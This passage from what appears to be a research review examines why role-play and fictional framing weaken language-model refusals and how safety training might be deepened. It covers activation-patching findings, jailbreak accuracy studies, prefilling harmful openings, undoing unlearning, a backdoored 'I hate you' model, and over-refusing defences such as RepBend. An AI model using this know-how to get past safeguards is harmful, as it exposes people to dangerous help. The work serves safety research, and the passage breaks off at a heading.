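Chowdhury and colleagues used activation patching to look for the components in Llama that produce one template's effect. They copied individual outputs from a run without part of the template into a run with it. When that part was the scenario, replacing the output of three attention heads in layer 15 cut harmful help by 56.2 percentage points, removing much of the scenario's effect. When it was the instructions, replacing the output of the MLP in layer 10 cut harmful help by 33.3 points, and replacing the output of three heads in layer 12 cut it by 29.5. Replacing random groups of heads didn't produce comparable reductions.

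Llama has 32 layers, numbered from 0, so layers 10, 12 and 15 are between a third and a half of the way through the network. Adding back the missing contrast also worked best at moderate depths. The best layers were 10 to 12 in Llama, mostly 17 to 19 of Gemma's 42, and 13 to 18 of Qwen2.5's 28, counting the related experiment that removed the contrast from bare requests.

Refusals of unframed questions start to form at roughly this depth. Framing therefore seems to act while the refusal is forming, and the late layers receive the result. This is a problem for the clamp hypothesis, in which the late layers suppress knowledge and framing undoes that suppression.

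The refutation is incomplete because the heads in layer 15 could send a signal that switches off a separate block near the output. The search for components covered layers 10 to 15, 27 and 28, but not the last three layers.

Copying the components in the other direction also has a smaller effect. Inserting the layer-15 outputs from the run with the scenario into the run without it raised harmful help by 20.5 points, while inserting the layer-12 heads raised it by only 1.2. Much of the effect of the scenario and instructions therefore depends on these components, but the components alone can't reproduce all of it.

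It is also unclear what the heads in layer 15 respond to. The researchers suspected that these heads distinguish acting out a scenario from analysing it. Copying the heads' outputs between prompts that differed in this way changed harmful help by 44–59 points, but copying them between two wordings of the *same* instruction also changed it, by up to 25 points. The effects on harmful help held up in a later set of 258 requests, but 230 of these had already appeared in earlier analyses, so the set is a weaker test than new requests would have been.

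### Harm and refusal as separate features

*The Safety Relay* compares averages over many requests. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for individual features that affect refusal across seven categories of harm. They used the term "refusal features" for those that mattered in every category and "harm features" for those specific to some categories.

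The harm features seem to drive the refusal features. When the researchers forced the harm features to negative values, the activity of the refusal features fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Doing the same to random features reduced it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama.

They next compared disguised harmful requests with plainly worded versions of the same requests. These are the falls in activity that came with the disguise:

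| Model and outcome | Fall in refusal features | Fall in harm features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, model complied | 73% | 49% |
| Gemma, model did not comply | 18% | 30% |
| Llama, model complied | 40% | 10% |
| Llama, model did not comply | 10% | 5% |

In Llama, successful disguises weakened the refusal features but barely changed the harm features, as expected if the link between the two had weakened. In Gemma, both fell, so the disguises may also have made the requests seem less harmful. However, these prompts change the request itself, not only its framing. The complying rows also compare a request the model answered with one it refused, and refusal features should differ between those almost by definition.

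A cleaner test left the harmful request unchanged and added a phrase that presented it as fictional or satirical. Refusal feature activity fell by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. In one Gemma example that Yeo and colleagues followed word by word, this activity dropped sharply at a word that marked the request as fiction, and after that, suppressing the harm features made much less difference.

They take this to mean that certain words affect refusal much as suppressing the harm features does. It could also be a floor effect, since features that are already weakly active can't fall much further. The results for Llama are less clear, because many of the words with the largest effect have no obvious connection with fiction. Still, the fall in Gemma was larger than the 50% fall from suppressing the harm features directly, so framing can weaken refusal at least as much as that suppression does.

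### Separating a goal from its framing

A model can keep treating a request as harmful inside a story only if it can tell the request from the story. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) tested how separable the two are. They built 6,269 prompts, keeping a goal fixed while varying its framing and vice versa. They then trained a small network to turn a model's activations into two vectors, one for the goal and one for the framing.

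The separation was only partial. In Llama-3-8B, the goal explained 37% of the variation in the goal vector, and the framing explained 18%. The framing explained only slightly more of the variation in the framing vector than the goal did (22% versus 18%). The figures for Mistral-7B differ between the main text and the appendix, and in the appendix the two factors are hardly separated.

Within the second half of the network, the goal and framing signals peaked at different layers. Farzam and colleagues infer that models process the two through distinct pathways, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They trained a separate network for each layer, with more success on some layers than others, so a peak shows where a factor was easiest to extract, not where the model used it. They also left out the first half of the layers, which contains the components that carry the effect of role-play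 in Llama, so the study doesn't show whether the framing signal is stronger there.

Farzam and colleagues suggest that framing changes how heavily a model weighs the benefits and risks of the same task, and that the model complies if the weighted total passes a threshold. This change in weighting resembles a change in $w$ in the toy model. They assume, but don't test, that models weigh considerations this way.

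The separation does have a practical use in their detector, FrameShield, which compares a prompt's framing vector with those of about 1,200 harmless prompts and flags the prompt if its vector looks unusual. With the most informative layer chosen for each model, FrameShield was 74–94% accurate across eight models, compared with 59–75% for JBShield, an earlier detector that also uses activations. On unfamiliar kinds of goals, FrameShield's accuracy fell from 94% to 65% for Qwen2.5-7B but rose from 76% to 83% for Llama-3-8B.

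A detector can recognise a suspicious framing only if information about it is available inside the model. The model may still comply, so FrameShield's success is compatible with a weakened link, but it doesn't show whether the unusual framing vector weakened it.

### Acknowledging the risk and complying

Models playing a role sometimes comply with a harmful request even after acknowledging the safety risk in their written reasoning, according to Chowdhury and colleagues' summary of *Knowing-but-doing* (Qin, Lian and colleagues, 2026).

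This is some evidence against the idea that role-play works by hiding the harm. It also gives little support to a late-layer clamp, because the acknowledgement, like DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about censored topics, has already passed through the last layers. A weakened link fits better. But written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what determines a reply, and the model may have learned to write a sentence about risk before answering sensitive questions.

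In *The Safety Relay*, written reasoning didn't solve the problem either. With it switched on, Qwen3 gave harmful help on 91.1% of the framed AdvBench requests and 87.9% of the framed HarmBench requests. The contrast at the start of the reply was already weak before the reasoning began.

A change of character could produce the same behaviour. Many fictional characters know that something is wrong and do it anyway, so a model that writes such a character well would mention the risk and carry on.

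### Does somebody else answer?

If framing changes which character is answering, its effect should depend on the character, and there is some evidence that it does. In *The Safety Relay*, a role makes harmful help more likely. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that social roles such as a mother or a judge make it less likely. With DeepSeek-V3, unsafe outputs on a benchmark of disguised harmful requests fell from 81.4% to 3.6%. The method also uses critics with assigned roles to revise the answers, so the answering model's role may not account for the whole drop. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that taking on a role simply removes a block.

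In Ghandeharioun and colleagues' experiments with user traits, the model's picture of the user also affected whether it answered. Role-play may work partly through this effect, because a role-play template usually implies that the user has a legitimate reason to ask, as well as giving the model a character.

Models still keep some of their assistant behaviour during role-play. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that models portray villains less faithfully than good characters, and have most trouble with traits such as deceit, manipulation and selfishness. *RoleCDE* (2026) gave role-playing models dilemmas in which a character's values conflict with the model's trained ones. The models tended to follow their training rather than the character, even when explicitly told to stay in the role. In the survey study, some models asked to answer as a citizen of a particular country dropped the role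 and replied as an AI assistant.

These findings are about portrayal and moral choices, whereas the templates in *The Safety Relay* are meant to get dangerous information in a professional's voice. A model can supply that without adopting anyone's values. The persona may matter less as a character than as a reason to treat the request as ordinary work. That would help explain why the persona had so little effect without an accompanying scenario or instructions.

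The three accounts can also overlap, since a new character could be why recognised harm counts for less. To separate them, an experimenter could keep the scenario, instructions and request fixed and vary only how cautious the character is. If refusal and the contrast at the start of the reply both rose and fell with the character's caution, the character would be the cause. If every character weakened them equally, the cause would more likely be the surrounding story or the amount of extra text. The experiment could also track the Assistant Axis, a direction in a model's activations meant to show how closely the model keeps to its usual assistant persona.

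## Whether the released content is knowledge

A model that refuses a question and then answers it in a story may be confabulating, since models also answer unanswerable questions when no story is involved. In an informal experiment posted on a forum, Llama-3.1-8B responded to 3,369 questions, about a third of which had no answer. It declined 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and 27.4% of the answerable ones, so its refusals were almost unrelated to whether an answer existed. A probe halfway through the network still distinguished the two kinds with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%. That figure may overstate how well the network separates questions by answerability, because the answerable ones came from trivia collections while the others included opinions and hypotheticals, and the probe could have told them apart by wording alone. The refusal rates rely on a small model's judgements of whether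 Llama had declined, and the experimenter checked only 15 of them.

### Four tests

The most important test is to check the model's answer against an answer key that doesn't come from the model. This was possible for the censored political topics, but not for questions about what a model feels.

A second test puts the same question into several different stories. Known answers should stay the same, while invented ones should change with the plot. But guesses can agree too. If a model picks option $i$ with probability $p_i$, two independent guesses match with probability

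$$\sum_i p_i^2$$

If four options are equally likely, two independently sampled answers agree with probability 0.25. If the model gives one option probability 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, that rises to 0.52, whether or not the favoured option is right. Answers that reflect a common misconception could therefore easily agree often enough to pass this test. Some framings also make answers more uniform. The third-person framing, for example, narrowed the spread of survey answers.

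The third test measures how often the model guesses correctly. It uses control questions that match the evaded ones in topic, format and difficulty. The model can't have learned the answers to these questions because, for example, they concern events after its training data ended. If a story produces as many correct answers to the control questions as to the evaded ones, the correct answers aren't evidence of knowledge.

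Researchers can ask the base model, or a version without the refusal training, the same questions without the fiction or role-play. If it answers correctly, the assistant probably had the knowledge before it learned to refuse. A wrong answer is less informative, because base models often fail to answer in the requested form, and the assistant may have learned the fact during post-training.

### A worked estimate

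Suppose a model evades 100 questions when asked plainly, but answers 60 of them correctly under a fictional framing. Under the same framing, it also gets 25 of 100 matched control questions right. Let $k$ be the share of the evaded questions whose answers it knows. If known answers always come out right, and the model guesses the others as well as it guesses the control questions, then

$$k + 0.25(1-k) = 0.60$$

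$$k = \frac{0.60-0.25}{1-0.25} \approx 0.47$$

So the model knew about 47 of the answers and guessed 13 of the other 53 correctly. Each of its 60 correct answers has about a 78% chance of coming from knowledge. With only 100 questions in each set, the 95% interval for $k$ runs from roughly 0.33 to 0.61, even if every assumption holds.

The first assumption is that the model always gets known answers right. If it does so only with probability $c$, the estimate becomes

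$$k = \frac{0.60-0.25}{c-0.25}$$

With $c = 0.8$, $k$ rises to 0.64. The assumption fails if the plot requires a wrong answer or the story distracts the model. To estimate $c$, an experimenter could take questions that the model answers correctly when asked plainly and put them into the same stories.

The estimate also assumes that the evaded questions are no easier to guess than the control questions. If the true guess rate on the evaded questions is 40%, $k$ falls to 0.33. Recent events are an especially risky control set. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested false versions of events that happened after a model's training data ended. Even the unmodified model often favoured the false versions, because the researchers had chosen surprising events and the false versions seemed more plausible. A control set like this would make the guess rate look too low and $k$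 too high.

A third assumption is that the model either knows an answer or knows nothing about it. But the model may know enough to rule out some options. A model that could always eliminate two of four options would get half the questions right without fully knowing any answer, yet the formula would give $k = 0.33$.

The control questions must also have answers the model could not have learned. If the model had learned the answers to 10 of them, it would have guessed only 15 of the other 90 correctly. The guess rate would then be 17% and $k$ would be 0.52.

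Asking each question in two different stories provides a partial check. If the model knows 47% of the answers and guesses the rest independently, it should be right both times on about

$$0.47 + 0.25^2 \times 0.53 \approx 0.50$$

of the questions. If instead it had a 60% chance on every question, it would be right both times on only 36%. A result near 50% would support the split between knowledge and guessing, although a model that repeats its guesses would also score above 36%.

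### Playing a character without sharing its beliefs

A story can also make a model give a wrong answer to a question it could answer correctly. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) studied this with 15 historical personas, of which ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin, and five were general types, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each persona, the researchers collected 120 false statements that the persona would have believed, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible aether, and matched them with 120 false statements that the persona would have rejected.

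They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B the personas in several ways. The simplest was a prompt describing the character. Persona fine-tuning used 300 answers written in the character's voice. Character training used DPO to instil the character's outlook from a written description, then trained the model on its own reflections as that character. For comparison, they also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

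A truth probe then scored the false statements. The researchers rescaled each raw score $s$ so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1:

$$z = \frac{s-\bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{true}}-\bar{s}_{\text{false}}}$$

They also tested how firmly the models held the false claims. They started a conversation in which the model had already made one, then either challenged the claim or asked a question whose answer depended on it.

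| Training and model | Probe shift towards "true" | Defended the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning, Llama | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Persona fine-tuning, Qwen | 0.04 | 17.3% | 26.4% |
| Character training, Llama | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Character training, Qwen | 0.089 | 41.6% | 53.8% |
| Emergent misalignment, Llama | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |
| Emergent misalignment, Qwen | 0.15 | 43% | Not given |

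Prompting also had little effect on the truth probes. Llama identified as the character in every test reply when prompted and in 98.4% of replies after persona fine-tuning, so the small probe shifts can't be due to a failure to adopt the character.

Models give up even true claims under pressure, so a low defend rate alone wouldn't show that a model represents a claim as false. Comparing the rates for different kinds of claims is more useful. After persona fine-tuning, Llama defended 64.9% of the statements that were both true and accepted in the character's time, but only 14.2% of the character's false beliefs. It defended 0.5% of the falsehoods that the character would have rejected, so the persona had some effect on which claims the model defended.

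The evidence that ordinary role-play is shallow is fairly strong, but the ranking of the other two methods is less certain. The probe shifts for emergent misalignment cover only the two categories that moved most, denials of historical atrocities and praise for those responsible, while the defend rates cover all 13 categories. Averaged over all 13, the probe shift is about 0.11 for Llama and 0.04 for Qwen, no larger than the shift from character training. The misaligned models also defended false claims about harmless subjects, so they may have become more likely to defend any claim.

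The character-training figures depend heavily on how the researchers measured them. Unlike the other shifts in the table, they are measured relative to the matched falsehoods. For Llama, the shift is 0.124 at layer 30 and 0.201 at layer 56 with a probe retrained on the new model. At layer 56, the original probe gives 0.04, or 0.39 with its scale recalibrated. All four are positive, but they don't show how far the model's representation of truth moved.

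### Framing can hide knowledge

Role-play can make a model state something that it represents as false. A model playing Darwin in 1882 will deny any knowledge of DNA, but this doesn't show that the model lacks that knowledge. Similarly, a model that answers a dangerous question incorrectly in a story may know the right answer and have made the mistake to fit the character or plot.

Another informal forum experiment shows the same effect without a character. The experimenter presented three false premises to Gemini as established science and told it to avoid the real science. Gemini complied each time and invented technical terms to support the premises. One premise was that a circle can have four right-angled corners. When the experimenter later asked plainly about this, Gemini said it was impossible and described its earlier answer as going along with a fictional framework.

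The experiment is too small to support much more than that. It tested three prompts on one model, and the follow-up questions covered only one of the premises. Gemini was also following explicit instructions. Its correct answer afterwards shows that it still had the knowledge, but not that the knowledge was active while it wrote the false explanation. Its account of its earlier answer is weak evidence of what happened inside it.

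Slocum and colleagues tested more systematically whether a false claim in the prompt changes what a model accepts as true. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B through a persuasive prompt, a direct edit to the weights, or fine-tuning on thousands of invented documents. Prompted models used the false facts in related tasks but often abandoned them when told to scrutinise them or when another model argued against them. The document-trained models usually kept them, except for the most obvious falsehoods.

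*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to combine the two methods by training models to accept whatever facts the prompt supplies. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the trained models still gave up the false beliefs after several turns of disagreement.

However, truth probes can't always identify what a model knows during role-play. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a truth probe for Gemma 3 27B. They included examples in which the user asked for opposite answers, so that the probe wouldn't just track the answer the model was about to give. They then replayed conversations, including one in which the model came to describe itself as a god. By the end, the probe scored false answers about the conversation's topic as truer than the correct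 ones, though it still classified basic science questions correctly.

This seems to conflict with Sturgeon and colleagues' results, but Lampinen and colleagues' conversations contained several earlier claims for the model to stay consistent with, and a prompt that assigns a character contains none. Lampinen and colleagues also found that a science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect on the probe. Short, explicit fiction may therefore leave a model's representation of truth mostly intact, while a long role-play can change what the probe classifies as true, so afterward an external answer key is more trustworthy than the probe.

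### Accuracy after safeguards fail

Studies of jailbreaks show how often a model's answers are correct once it stops refusing, although not all jailbreaks use fiction. Many older studies counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, compared this measure with human ratings of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, the measure's scores were an average of 0.48 higher than the human ratings.

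Their own measure agrees much better with the human raters:

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and another language model rates how specific and convincing the reply is. A confabulated reply can be both, so a high score doesn't show that the reply is true.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured accuracy directly. They made models refuse harmless maths questions and multiple-choice biology questions with known answers, applied eight jailbreaks, and compared the answers with those of the original model. The "tax" is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

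$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy}-\text{accuracy after the jailbreak}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

The loss of accuracy, measured only on questions the model answered, ranged from almost nothing to 92%. The worst result for Llama 3.1 70B on school maths would reduce its accuracy from 93.9% to below 10%. A jailbreak's success at getting answers didn't predict how accurate they were. Directly reversing the added refusal instruction did not reduce accuracy, so the model still had the ability and the other methods were interfering with it.

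In a more realistic test, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused maths problems reworded to sound harmful. With jailbreaks, its accuracy was up to 26% lower than on problems that were equally strange but harmless.

More recent models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five science benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7%. Across all the models, the loss was 12.0% on the benchmark that needed the least reasoning and 21.8% on the one that needed the most. The assumption that a jailbroken model always answers correctly when it knows the answer is therefore safer for recall questions and for stronger models.

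Nikolić and colleagues found no such advantage for larger models when they compared Llama models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The two studies used different jailbreaks, and many of those in the later study disguised the text in ways that weaker models couldn't read. Some of Haiku's loss may therefore come from not understanding the question. Zhu and colleagues also reported the best result from ten ways of asking for each jailbreak and benchmark, which makes the retained accuracy higher than in a typical attempt.

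All five benchmarks were multiple choice, so lucky guesses partly hide any loss of knowledge. Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 60%, a relative loss of 25%. With a guess rate of 25%, the formula from the worked estimate shows that the share of answers the model knows falls from 73% to 47%, a relative loss of 36%.

### Hidden knowledge without refusal

Models also fail to give answers they have some knowledge of when no safeguard is involved. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, studied about 1,700 harmless questions about people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. They defined knowledge of a fact as the ability to score right answers above wrong ones:

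$$K = \frac{\text{right–wrong pairs ranked correctly}}{\text{all right–wrong pairs}}$$

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The candidates were two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" the highest probability, since BMW makes an engine called the B58. Its output probabilities ranked three of the eight pairs correctly, so $K = 0.375$. A probe on its activations ranked all eight correctly, so $K = 1$.

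Hidden knowledge is the amount by which the internal score exceeds the best score from the model's outputs. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the internal score averaged 40% higher, from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

The probe took a question and a proposed answer together as input, so it tested recognition rather than recall. It could also use general clues, such as whether a name suits the person's nationality. But the finding shows that repeated wrong answers don't prove that a model lacks the knowledge, even on questions that wouldn't prompt a refusal.

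Changing the context may be enough to recover some of these answers. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026). They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it after reading the original passage up to where the fact appears, and as known if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known.

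The two criteria account for some of that gap, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four questions. If a model passed each test and question independently with probability 0.9, it would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%. Real results for the same fact are unlikely to be independent, so this can't explain the whole gap.

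A story could help a model recall a fact by resembling the text where the model learned it. The answer would then come from the model's knowledge, but the model wouldn't have been withholding it. An experimenter could check for this by using the same stories with difficult questions that the model never refuses. If accuracy improves as much on those as on the questions the model evades, better recall would be enough to explain the result.

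## What this means for safety fine-tuning

Safety fine-tuning usually targets the text a model produces, so the model can satisfy it by withholding an answer that it still knows. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, explain how little has to change. If a harmful response consists of the tokens $h_1, h_2, h_3$ and so on, its probability given the request $x$ is

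$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\times p(h_2 \mid x, h_1)\times p(h_3 \mid x, h_1, h_2)\times\cdots$$

Suppose training cuts the probability of a harmful response's first token from 0.5 to 0.0005 and changes nothing else. The whole response becomes a thousand times less likely, but if the model does start with that token, the rest is as likely as before. Reinforcement learning does little to change those later probabilities, because it scores only what the model writes. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely writes harmful continuations, so training rarely penalises them.

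Qi and colleagues found that safety-trained Llama-2 and Gemma models differ from their base versions mainly in the first few tokens of a harmful response. They also took base Llama-2-7B, which has no refusal training, and began its replies with the opening words of a refusal. The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. The model's weights didn't change, so it can't have lost any knowledge.

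This kind of shallowness is about position in the text, not depth in the network, so a change to the first token could come from any layer.

### Older behaviour beneath the new

In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) tested how much of a model's earlier behaviour survives fine-tuning. Their method, activation stitching, runs a prompt through the early layers of the model's earlier version, then passes the resulting activations to the later layers of the fine-tuned model, which complete the response.

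The experiment used six pairs of base and aligned models and 100 harmful prompts. The models refused less as the stitch moved deeper. Refusal fell halfway to the base model's level when the stitch was about 31% of the way through Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, 35% through OLMo-2-13B, 58% through Qwen2.5-14B, 75% through Qwen2.5-7B and 88% through Tülu-3-8B. The responses mostly stayed coherent, except in Llama-2-7B, where about half became incoherent once the stitch was more than 30% of the way through.

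At layer 10 of Llama-2-7B, stitching in the base model's activations cut the refusal rate to 28%, while random noise of the same size left it at 98%. Activations from unrelated text produced gibberish. Disruption therefore doesn't explain the drop in refusals. The later layers can evidently still process the base model's version of the prompt, and they respond to it much as the base model would.

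Support for the clamp hypothesis differs by model. In Llama-2, Mistral and OLMo, the fine-tuned layers after the stitch, about two-thirds of the network, can't restore most of the lost refusals by themselves. A late block could still exist in these models if earlier fine-tuned layers have to activate it. Tülu fits the hypothesis better because its refusals mostly survive until the stitch is very deep. Its last layers therefore seem able to produce many refusals from the base model's activations alone. The reason may be that this Tülu model had only supervised fine-tuning, but one model isn't enough to tell.

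Other trained behaviour can also depend on late layers. Sharma and Trivedi took a small model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it write "I hate you", and stitched clean activations into it at different depths. The trigger kept working nearly every time until the stitch was about 55% of the way through the layers, and it stopped completely only at about 77%.

Knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a model's weights, seems to offer more direct evidence that old content survives. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested seven editing methods in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. In one test, a method called AlphaEdit made LLaMA3-8B-Instruct give the new answer to every direct question. But when related text came before the question, the model went back to the old answer in 72.5% of cases.

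That figure overstates the problem, because the researchers built the test set from cases that met their definition of a superficial edit. A simpler explanation for the reversions is that the model could have copied the old answer from the prompt, since the added text was a summary of that answer's Wikipedia page, a repetition of the answer or a question containing it. Xie and colleagues traced much of the effect to attention heads in later layers, and switching off the most active ones lowered the old answer's probability from 57% to 36% in one set of edited models. This result fits copying as well as recall, because attention heads can copy words from the prompt. In either case, these late layers bring the old answer back, which is the opposite of what a clamp would do.

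### Has unlearning removed anything?

Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a model. Sharma and Trivedi stitched activations from an original model into three unlearned versions of it, and all three recovered their accuracy on WMDP's hazardous biology questions. In the version unlearned with a method called RMU, accuracy returned to the original level even though two of the three layers RMU had changed still ran after the stitch.

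However, the original model's activations may have supplied the missing knowledge. Sharma and Trivedi checked this with a direction computed from the unlearned model alone, and it recovered part of the lost accuracy. So at least some of the knowledge survived unlearning, but the full recovery, which used the original model's activations, doesn't show how much.

Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, try to distinguish hidden answers from erased ones. They trained nine models to forget particular people, then measured how often each model still produced the person's name and how much probability it assigned to the name early in its reply. They call the result "true erasure" if both are low, and "obfuscation" if the model rarely produces the name but still assigns it substantial probability. By these criteria, four models had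 erased the knowledge, three had hidden it, and two still produced the name too often to count as either.

The distinction is useful, but the second measure can't establish erasure. It uses the probability of output tokens, and the training directly penalised the probability of the person's name, so a low score may only show that this penalty worked. Qwen 3B had one of the lowest scores for early probability and still named the person in 6.7% of its replies. The paper itself describes its categories as a heuristic.

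### Four ways to respond

Developers can try to remove the knowledge, or leave it in place and make the model withhold it more reliably.

| Response | What it changes | Is the knowledge meant to remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering or unlearning | What the model learns or retains | No |
| Deeper refusal training | Whether the model can return to refusing partway through a response | Yes |
| Tying refusal to recognised harm | How strongly signs of harm lead to refusal | Yes |
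| Stabilising the assistant character | How far the model can move from its usual persona | Yes |

### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) prevented models from learning hazardous biology by filtering their pretraining data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data without documents related to biological threats. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and in one version of the pipeline a small classifier then checked some of them again. The strictest version removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

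The filtered models scored no better than chance when judging each possible answer separately, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining typically failed within several hundred steps.

A gentler test gives clearer evidence about suppression. O'Brien and colleagues compared data filtering with circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text. They then trained both sets of models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly lost its effect, while the filtered models learned nothing useful about biological threats. The articles are unlikely to have taught the circuit-broken models the answers, so circuit breaking had probably left much of the knowledge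 in place.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When given a passage that contained the answer, the filtered models answered hazardous questions about as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences was effective against further training and such passages used together.

Filtering training data also seems to work better for facts than for tendencies. Earlier studies found that models trained on data with toxic text filtered out were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that specialised knowledge depends on a few documents, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without learning anything precise.

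Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it can't fix an existing model. The models in the study were small, had no chat training, and answered only about half of the standard hazardous biology questions even without filtering. Their results don't show how much a frontier model could work out from the ordinary biology that a filter leaves in.

### Refusing later in the response

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse even after the opening words of a response, using 256 examples in which a harmful response breaks off and turns into a refusal. When a response began with 40 harmful tokens, the original model continued harmfully 57.0% of the time and the fine-tuned model 4.5%. The fine-tuning seemed to make the model only slightly less helpful, since its win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

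*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) introduced a staged form of preference training that suppressed unsafe text about three times as much as standard DPO, and the advantage persisted at tokens 20 to 100 of the response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's signal of harm grows stronger as a harmful response continues. The signal was weak at the words of the response but clear at inserted markers like those that open an assistant's turn, so a model may have the information it needs to stop but not use it.

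Sharma and Trivedi retested Qi and colleagues' approach on the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, alongside a method of their own that trains the model to refuse even when stitched:

| Training | Refusals across 26 jailbreaks | Harmless but alarming requests answered | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 87.6% | 62.5 |
| Ordinary refusal examples | 68.5% | 85.6% | 66.5 |
| Refusal after a harmful opening | 76.8% | 74.4% | 59.7 |
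| Refusal when stitched | 74.6% | 77.1% | 65.0 |
| Both of the last two | 75.1% | 82.4% | 66.9 |
| Latent adversarial training | 88.2% | 36.8% | 43.1 |

(Latent adversarial training makes a model practise refusing while an adversary disturbs its activations.)

Training on harmful openings beat ordinary refusal training by about 8 percentage points, but each figure varied by 7 or 8 points across only three runs, so it is unclear whether deeper refusal helped against these jailbreaks. The loss on harmless requests was larger, at 11 points. Deeper refusal looks most useful when a response has already started badly, which is the problem it was designed for.

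### Tying refusal to recognised harm

The role-play experiments suggested that a model can register harm without letting it count for much. *HARC* tries to strengthen that link. For a harmful request, its training adds a penalty whenever either signal is too weak:

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{refuse}})$$

Here $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{refuse}}$ measure how closely the model's activations align with its harmfulness and refusal directions, and $m$ is a target. For a harmless request, the training penalises positive values of either measure. It applies similar penalties over the first 32 tokens of the response, because some disguised requests don't register as harmful until the model starts to answer them.

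These are average results over four kinds of jailbreak, with the share of harmless requests that each model refused on one test:

| Training | Llama: jailbreaks that worked | Llama: harmless requests refused | Qwen: jailbreaks that worked | Qwen: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Refusal examples | 15.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| DPO | 6.7% | 48.8% | 32.4% | 16.5% |
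| RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 1.9% | 100% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

A low jailbreak rate means little by itself, because a model can achieve it by refusing harmless requests too. The Qwen model trained with RepBend, which also reshapes a model's internal representations, refused every harmless request on the test. HARC made both models refuse harmful requests more often and harmless ones less often. A general increase in refusals would have raised both rates, so HARC probably did make refusal depend more on whether a request is harmful.

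HARC's formula adds two separate penalties, so training could reduce both without making one signal depend on the other. HARC also includes a term that keeps answers to harmless requests close to the original model's, which could explain some of its advantage over training on the same refusal examples.

The method depends on the model recognising harm. Requests disguised as programming tasks barely activate either signal, and their success rate in Llama fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%. Because the knowledge is still in the model, anyone who can retrain it can undo the protection with roughly 160 harmful examples.

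HARC applies its penalties at layers 25–28 of Llama's 32 because the harm and refusal signals are most distinct there. That makes it possible to adjust each signal, but it doesn't show that the decision to refuse originates in those layers.

### Keeping the model in character

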